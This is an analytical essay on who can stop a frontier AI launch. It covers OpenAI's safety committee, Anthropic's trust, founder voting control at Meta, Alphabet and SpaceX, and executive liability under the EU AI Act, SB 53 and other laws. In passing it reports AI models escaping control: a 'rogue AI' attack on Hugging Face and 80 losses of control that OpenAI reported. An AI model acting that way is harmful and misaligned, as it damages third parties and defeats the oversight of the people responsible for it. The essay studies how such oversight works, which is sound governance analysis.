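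The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, although the two boards have almost the same members. Employees on loan from the company could explain test results very well, but they might hesitate to criticise executives they will soon work for again.

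The committee should have its own staff. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about 0.006% of what the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth at the end of 2025. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of the critics, said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. OpenAI has not shown that the committee can hire staff.

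### Paul Christiano and the deadlines of October 2026

On 9 September 2026, the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board, and his appointment answers some of these criticisms. He also joined the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

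Christiano is unlikely to be a complacent member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these were subjective estimates, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Still, he has only one vote on the committee. He also works as an adviser at a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI, so he too seems to be a part-time overseer.

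The agreements include Delaware's requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on OpenAI Group's board. With Christiano's appointment, the Foundation meets that condition.

California's wording can be read as stricter. It requires "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to the directors of October 2025, OpenAI still had to move one of them off the company's board. OpenAI supported this reading when it described its structure and promised that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Moving a director would have reduced the overlap by one, whereas adding Christiano left all nine in place. The Foundation said that his appointment built on its commitments to the two states, but did not say that it fulfilled this one.

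OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September and does not appear to have done so since, although it could have released it quietly. The critics want the report to describe when the committee has used its powers and whether staff told the committee about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

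Disclosing the committee's delays would also fit Christiano's view that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the committee's two formal requests for delay. The committee could disclose each delay six months later, with the model's name and the reason, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. This would burden OpenAI little and let outsiders see whether the committee ever delays an important model.

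### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are more independent than OpenAI's committee, but they have much less say over individual launches. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that let it elect one of five directors at first and would eventually let it elect a majority. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, including Christiano, but trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither Dario Amodei nor the investors pick later ones. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

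The trustees were slow to use their power to elect directors. Around the end of 2024, critics complained that the trustees had elected only one of the three directors they were entitled to elect, and that none of the remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board in May 2025.

Electing directors is a slow way to stop a model. Trustees who opposed a launch would have to persuade the board to forbid it. If the board refused, they could replace the directors they had elected and hope the new ones acted before the launch. Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on training, tests and risks, so they might well hear of a dangerous model in time. But in the Tuesday example, asking about the filters on Friday would not by itself delay the launch.

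Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out in 2024 that directors elected by the trust also have duties to shareholders. He was confident that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. Directors of a public benefit corporation could probably still defend dismissing a chief executive over safety if they had carefully weighed the company's purpose and shareholders' interests. OpenAI's directors have a clearer mandate because they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety.

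The trustees have few direct powers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They can veto Risk Reports that rest largely on a marginal risk argument, but not changes to the policy itself. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an external review, but this does not delay a launch. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days and does not promise to wait for them.

OpenAI's committee apparently reviews each major model before launch, but its members answer to a Foundation whose wealth depends on the company. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, but in most cases they can stop a launch only through the directors. If Anthropic required the trustees' consent for its riskiest launches, however it justified them, the trust would be a stronger check than OpenAI's committee.

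### Developers without a comparable body

The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon named no board committee or outside trust that the company had to satisfy before a launch. Google DeepMind came closest, but the governance bodies it gave as examples were internal councils. Later rules may differ, and the voluntary accord that Google, Meta and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for a board committee. Such a committee's power would depend partly on who can remove its members. At OpenAI, Altman cannot dismiss Kolter, but a chief executive who controls most shareholder votes could replace any director who delayed a model.

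## Founders whose votes outweigh the board

Because shareholders elect the directors, a board has least power over a chief executive who casts most of the votes.

Suppose a company's founder and chief executive holds 60% of the shareholder votes, and the eleven other directors vote to hold back a model. The decision binds the founder for now. But Delaware law normally lets shareholders with a majority of the votes remove directors without giving a reason, so the founder could remove the eleven, elect others and ask them to approve the launch.

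In 2019, Eddie Lampert, who controlled the American retailer Sears Hometown, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a board committee's plan to liquidate part of the company. A Delaware judge ruled in 2024 that this was lawful because Lampert had reasonably believed that the plan would destroy value. Because the judge examined his reasons, a founder who removed directors to rush out a dangerous model could face a similar inquiry, though probably long after the launch.

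Founders rarely have to go this far, because a director who expects to lose a confrontation may never start it.

### Ten votes per share

Many founders use dual-class shares to keep control after selling most of their company. Founders usually hold the class with more votes per share, typically ten votes compared with one for an ordinary share.

If the founder owns a fraction *s* of all shares, the founder has 10*s* votes for everyone else's 1 − *s*. The founder's share of the votes is therefore 10*s*/(10*s* + 1 − *s*). This is a majority when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above one eleventh (about 9.1%).

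| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13.5% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 90.9% |

If each founder share carries *k* votes and every other share carries one, a founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company's shares to hold a majority of the votes. With 20 votes per founder share, that is about 4.8%. A company can lower this threshold further by issuing shares with no votes.

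### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta's shares on 1 April 2026 and had 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He could sell almost a third of his stake and still have a majority of the votes, if the shares he sold became ordinary ones, as they normally would.

Zuckerberg also chairs the board, and all twelve directors face election every year. The other eleven count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, although Nasdaq does not require a company with a controlling shareholder to have an independent majority. Nasdaq's test concerns directors' ties to the company, so a director can pass it and still owe their seat to the chief executive's votes.

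Other shareholders have repeatedly tried to end this arrangement. In May 2026, a proposal to move to one vote per share over about seven years got 26.5% of the votes cast for or against it, based on the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The blog post *Meta AGM Results* estimates that support was 85.2% excluding Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he voted them all against it. One director, John Elkann, kept his seat with 82.7% support overall, but the same method puts his support at only 44.6% of the other votes.

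### Alphabet

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, jointly control its parent, Alphabet. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). They can elect or defeat any director by voting together, but the other shareholders decide the outcome if the two disagree.

Page and Brin owe their voting majority to a third class of Alphabet shares, which has no votes and makes up 45% of the company. If each of those shares had one vote, the founders' ten-vote shares would carry only about 38% of the total. Alphabet pays its staff in non-voting shares, so stock awards reduce the founders' ownership without reducing their control, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, points out.

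Neither of Alphabet's founders is its chief executive. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet and Google with less than 1% of the votes. If the directors told him to hold back a Gemini model and he refused, they could dismiss him, and he could not use his own votes to replace them. As long as the founders support the directors or stay out of the dispute, Alphabet's board can therefore credibly threaten to dismiss its chief executive, while Meta's board cannot.

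Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have their own interests in decisions about its AI models. Both sit on the board and own enormous stakes in the company, and Brin has worked on Gemini himself. In a 2025 memo to the people building it, he wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence was under way and recommended working 60 hours a week. If Pichai wanted to delay a model and the founders wanted to launch it, their voting control would weaken his position.

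A proposal for equal voting rights at Alphabet received 31.1% of shareholders' votes in June 2026. Without the shares that carry ten votes each, support was an estimated 95.9%, assuming the holders of those shares all voted against it.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk has the most control of these founders. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, he held 12.3% of its one-vote shares and 93.6% of its ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Selling new one-vote shares to the public would have lowered that figure somewhat. These percentages imply that he owned roughly half of the voting shares, so giving every share one vote might still have left him close to a majority.

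Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk could choose most of the directors with a minority of the overall votes. For example, if he sold shares until he owned 6% of the company, and his remaining shares were all of the ten-vote shares, he would have about 39% of the votes. SpaceX also said it would use the exemptions from independence rules that Nasdaq gives controlled companies. According to New Space Economy's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), the company acknowledged that nobody but Musk can fire him.

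SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay award at Tesla. An appeal court later restored the award. New Space Economy reports that SpaceX's shareholders must take disputes to arbitration rather than court, and need $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to submit a proposal.

xAI's public benefit status did not last until the merger. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a corporation with a stated public purpose, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had given up this status by May 2024. SpaceX describes itself simply as a Texas corporation in its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). A director who opposed a profitable Grok release therefore probably has no public purpose to cite and would have to argue that a disaster would hurt SpaceX.

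### What a dissenting director can still do

A director who opposes a release at one of these companies should first go to the other directors. At Meta, the independent directors can meet without Zuckerberg, and the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call a special board meeting without his agreement. The board met only eight times in 2025, so a launch could easily fall between meetings.

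Alphabet's directors have better tools. Its risk and compliance committee, which the board created in October 2025, can investigate with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. The board and its committees can also hire outside advisers without management's consent, so a worried committee could pay for an independent test of a model. The committee met only once that year, and there is no public sign that it has ever commissioned such a test. An Alphabet director could also appeal to Page and Brin to overrule Pichai, whereas at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive is the controlling shareholder.

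If persuasion fails, the director can ask to have their dissent recorded in the minutes. This prevents management from claiming later that the board was unanimous, though it does not stop the launch. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing at a Delaware company such as Meta or Alphabet can often obtain board minutes through the courts, but SpaceX's shareholders may find this harder.

**Resignation** is more public. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. If the director writes a letter about the disagreement, the company must publish it. All three companies are now listed, so even a SpaceX director could put an objection on the public record by resigning, which is probably the strongest option a director has there. But a director can do this only once,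 and loses access to information and a vote on the next model, while the founder helps choose the replacement.

Most of these directors could easily afford to resign. Dina Powell McCormick, who left Meta's board in December 2025 and later joined its management, lost unvested stock worth about $1.3 million at the price Meta had used for that year's awards. Meta's other directors include the heads of several large companies, who could afford a loss of that size.

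A director could inform regulators, who might have power over the company, though the rules don't fit a director's situation well. California's Senate Bill 53 provides a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but a planned launch is not yet an incident. Its whistleblower protection covers employees who work on these risks, so an outside director probably would not qualify. Directors also have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so one who believed a launch would break the law should take the time to get independent legal advice before sending a regulator the test results, which could delay the report.

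A court is more likely to help a director see a safety report than to block the model's launch. Delaware and Texas both give directors a right, enforceable in court, to inspect company records for purposes connected with their role, which could help if management was hiding a bad result. Judges are much more reluctant to second-guess a business decision, so a director who had seen all the evidence and lost the vote would have little chance of stopping a launch unless it was illegal or the other directors had acted disloyally. At SpaceX, a director who sued as a shareholder might also have to go to arbitration.

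These options work best together. A director could demand the evidence, record a dissent and resign with a letter that gives the reasons without revealing anything dangerous. The founder could still launch the model, but customers, staff and regulators would know that a director had seen the evidence and resigned over it.

### Could founder control protect a pause?

Meta's board defends the company's dual-class share structure by saying it lets the company focus on the long term. A founder who controls the votes doesn't have to worry that investors will demand a new chief executive after a poor quarter. The same protection could help a founder who wanted to withhold a profitable model for a year. If each share carried one vote, investors who disagreed could replace the directors and have the new board launch the model.

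Meta adds that "various studies" show such structures do not hinder performance, without naming any. The research is mixed. Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu (2016) found that dual-class companies faced less short-term market pressure, grew sales faster and spent more on research than similar companies with one class of shares, which supports the board's argument. But Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that the more insiders' votes exceeded their ownership, the more chief executives were paid and the more likely they were to make acquisitions that lost shareholders money. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than comparable companies when they go public, but that this advantage fades over the following years.

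These studies measure how founder control affects shareholders, which is a poor guide to how it affects safety. A year-long pause that prevented a catastrophe could look like bad management, because the data would not show the catastrophe.

Zuckerberg's record on AI is more direct evidence. The investors who proposed equal voting at Meta complained that its shares lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 amid alarm over AI spending, but Meta went on to spend more. Founder control evidently can protect an expensive and unpopular decision, but Zuckerberg used it to build AI faster. His delay of a Muse model might be an example of using it to slow down, but nobody outside the company knows what the delay cost.

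Defenders of founder control can fairly point out that ordinary shareholders don't seem very interested in AI risks either. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data in AI got 32.9%, and one on data protection in its chatbots got 21.3%, according to *Meta AGM Results*. At Alphabet, a proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter got an estimated 11.5%, excluding the shares that carry ten votes each. None of these proposals concerned catastrophic harm, and shareholders may have thought them badly drafted. Still, the same investors overwhelmingly wanted equal votes, so they were willing to oppose management on an issue they cared about. Giving them control might make it easier to remove a chief executive, whether reckless or cautious.

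Founder control could make a long pause possible if the founder believed in it, but it also makes a reckless launch much harder to stop. A company could keep that advantage and reduce the danger by leaving the founder in charge of the business, but letting the directors who oversee safety block a release and barring the founder from dismissing them.

Meta offers a partial precedent for limiting a founder's power over one kind of decision. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case against the company on terms meant to end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Only a committee of independent directors can now recommend who joins or leaves the board's privacy committee. The privacy committee also oversees whether Meta's generative AI products comply with the law, though Meta has not said that the committee can delay a model. Zuckerberg kept his voting majority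 and Meta is still very profitable, so a limit like this need not make a founder lose control of the company.

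## Legal responsibility of executives and directors

A founder who controls the votes can replace a company's directors, but not a judge or a regulator. The law could therefore hold a chief executive to account where the board cannot. Whether it does depends largely on whether it places duties on a named person, on a body such as the board, or only on the company. If only the company is liable, it pays the fine, and the executive who made the decision may lose nothing.

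### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Its code of practice describes how to do so. The code is not legally binding, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

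Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, recommends how to divide responsibility for risks within a company. Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or of product, manage them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A board committee or other independent body oversees the process, and someone such as a head of internal audit reports to it on whether the process is adequate. A company that does all this, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment.

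The most useful part is the rule that the monitor must not run research, which would probably disqualify OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but it has not said so.

Commitment 8 doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a release or require any officer to sign anything. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Act doesn't provide for fining the developer's chief executive.

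### State laws in the United States

Legislators in several American states have written rules for frontier developers, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the framework must document the company's governance structures and assess catastrophic risk from internal use. A framework can comply whether it gives the chief executive final authority or requires the board's approval.

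A developer that does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

California's SB 53 does not require an officer to certify compliance. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

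SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. A chief executive who has received a report will find it harder to claim ignorance of the danger later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version that legislators passed in 2025. As in California, the developer pays the penalties.

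### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by launching the model without the required safeguards against misalignment.

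OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

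Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. This criticism is fair because OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report for the model whose launch depended on it. OpenAI's reading could still be correct, and a regulator would have to decide whether a company may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour.

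The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no finding or fine appears to have followed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project made a second claim in September, that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California handles such claims will influence policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

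Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, describe it honestly and follow it. A law like this gives developers a reason to promise less, because a plan with fewer commitments is harder to violate.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its SB 53 framework. Critics at Not For Private Gain call it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, it omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model. The Preparedness Framework also provides for outside testing, subject to conditions, but the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts. The new framework applies mainly to models released to customers.

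Section 6 of OpenAI's document, which covers responsibility for managing risk in less than a page, assigns compliance to subsidiaries and names no individual. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee risk "for EU purposes". They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but the document gives them no express power over a launch decision made in San Francisco.

Section 6 refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the final say, for "additional detail" about deployment decisions. It is unclear whether this reference makes Appendix B enforceable under SB 53. A regulator could argue that OpenAI has made the appendix part of its legal framework, while OpenAI could answer that it only told readers where to find more information. If OpenAI's reading is correct, a launch that bypassed the procedure in Appendix B might break a company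 rule but not violate SB 53.

The newer document also says a model "may be approved" if its residual risk is acceptable, but not who approves it. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document and presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Irish board "for oversight". This process involves more people than changing the Preparedness Framework does, but OpenAI doesn't say that either body can reject a change.

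### Suing the company or the chief executive

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law as passed, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but the attack injured nobody. The European code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and a company that signs it should report one within five days of learning that its model was involved.

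In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom has since signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The attorney general instead sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", a placeholder for parties the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000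 in total. A court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an order restricting how OpenAI operates, which could affect Altman's decisions far more than the fines.

Florida sued Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities, in a complaint dated 1 June 2026. The complaint accuses them of negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026). The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The claims are unproven and concern a consumer product rather than a go/no-go decision on catastrophic risk. But the case shows that a state can sue a chief executive without a special AI law.

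Under ordinary American law, officers can be personally liable for wrongs they took part in, but holding the top job is not enough to make them liable. A plaintiff would therefore have to prove what the chief executive knew and did, which is difficult when the company publicly attributes every decision to "we".

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware law also places a duty of oversight on directors and officers as individuals. The duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations including illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. Judges in later cases held that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports.

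For years, hardly any shareholder suit over a board's failure to monitor risks got past its early stages. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that made only food. Managers had received alarming test results, but no rule required them to tell the directors.

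A judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no system for bringing safety complaints to the directors. The board treated the first 737 MAX crash largely as a public-relations problem. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle them.

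In 2023, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company, another judge confirmed that officers also owe this duty of oversight. Most officers have to watch for problems in their own area and report them upwards, but a chief executive has to do this for the whole company. The court later dismissed the case, partly because the directors had responded to the warnings.

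Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith. A board does not breach the duty merely by being careless or having a mediocre reporting system. The judge in the Caremark case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they must also first show that its board cannot judge the claim impartially, and any money they win goes to the company. People harmed by an AI model could not bring such a suit if they were not shareholders.

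Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to ordinary business risks, as opposed to breaches of the law. A dangerous launch used to look like a business risk, but SB 53 may have changed that by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. If a chief executive knowingly let the company break its framework, the company could face a $1 million fine and shareholders could now bring an oversight claim against the executive. The claim could turn out to be the greater threat, but no court has yet decided such a case.

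The events before the attack on Hugging Face show how hard such a case would be. OpenAI had monitoring, incident responders and a safety committee, so a plaintiff could not easily claim that it had no reporting system. Nobody has shown that warnings from May and June reached Altman or the directors. After July, Altman and the directors all knew about the danger, but OpenAI paused training and tightened its monitoring, and even an inadequate response usually rebuts a charge of bad faith.

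The prospect of a trial can still influence executives, who may fear questions under oath more than a judgment that insurers would largely pay. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of Meta reached a $190 million settlement in a suit over their oversight of privacy. They settled on the second day of trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

### The White House accord

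On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai, according to CBS News. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI instead of Altman.

The companies promised "robust internal controls", an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help, particularly at companies without such a committee. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump described it as morally binding.

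A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's public statements about safety were deceptive, and a company that publicly said it followed the accord while ignoring it could face a similar claim. Companies may respond by making vaguer promises. If an accord doesn't specify what the auditor examines, or whether the committee can stop a launch, a court has little basis for deciding whether a company has kept to it.

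### Executives who have to sign

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in every quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told its auditors and audit committee about serious weaknesses. An executive who willfully signs a false certification can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

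Few executives have been prosecuted for certifying false financial reports. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was acquitted in 2005, though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud. Signing such a report makes it harder for an executive to deny responsibility, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.

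Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act, but did more to improve reported profits through business decisions such as cutting research spending. They could not separate the effect of certification from those of the Act's other rules or the scandals. If frontier developers responded in the same way, a chief executive who had to certify each public release might keep more models for internal use. To prevent this, a certification rule would need to cover internal use and training as well.

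Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, assigns responsibility in advance. Regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One case closely resembles a go/no-go decision. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and, in 2023, fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. Regulators could fine him without showing that he intended harm, and they could examine his preparations for the launch as well as the outcome.

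In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. Regulators have fined few senior managers, and nobody appears to have been convicted under a related law against causing a bank to fail through a reckless decision. The regime's main effect may be that managers keep better records and ask more questions before they sign.

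Accountants and banks have much more settled standards than AI developers. A chief executive could not honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, and a law requiring it would lead to either meaningless signatures or very few launches. But the chief executive could certify facts, such as that they have read the SAG's recommendation, that their decision follows or departs from it, and that the board has received every serious objection. An outside auditor could check most of these.

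### Is the chief executive accountable in law?

The table shows whom each rule reaches.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 | Company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Company | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers | Damages paid to the company |
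| White House accord | Company, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Fines and prison |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Named managers | Fines and bans |

Current law holds frontier AI developers accountable, but their chief executives only to a small extent. The AI laws in force in Europe and California don't specify who is personally responsible for a company's decisions, and the older laws under which individuals can be held liable require proof of personal involvement or bad faith. Defenders of giving chief executives final authority argue that one identifiable person will answer for each decision, but a chief executive, especially a founder with voting control, could keep both job and salary even if the company paid the largest possible European fine.

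There is a reasonable case for punishing only the company. Executives who feared prison might hold back useful models, and a company could make a junior officer take the blame for a decision the chief executive had effectively made. The British approach reduces these problems because it assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong and requires executives only to take reasonable steps.

A smaller change would build on the transparency report that SB 53 already requires developers to publish when they release a new frontier model. If the person who approved the release had to be named in the report and sign it, a court or regulator would at least know whom to question.
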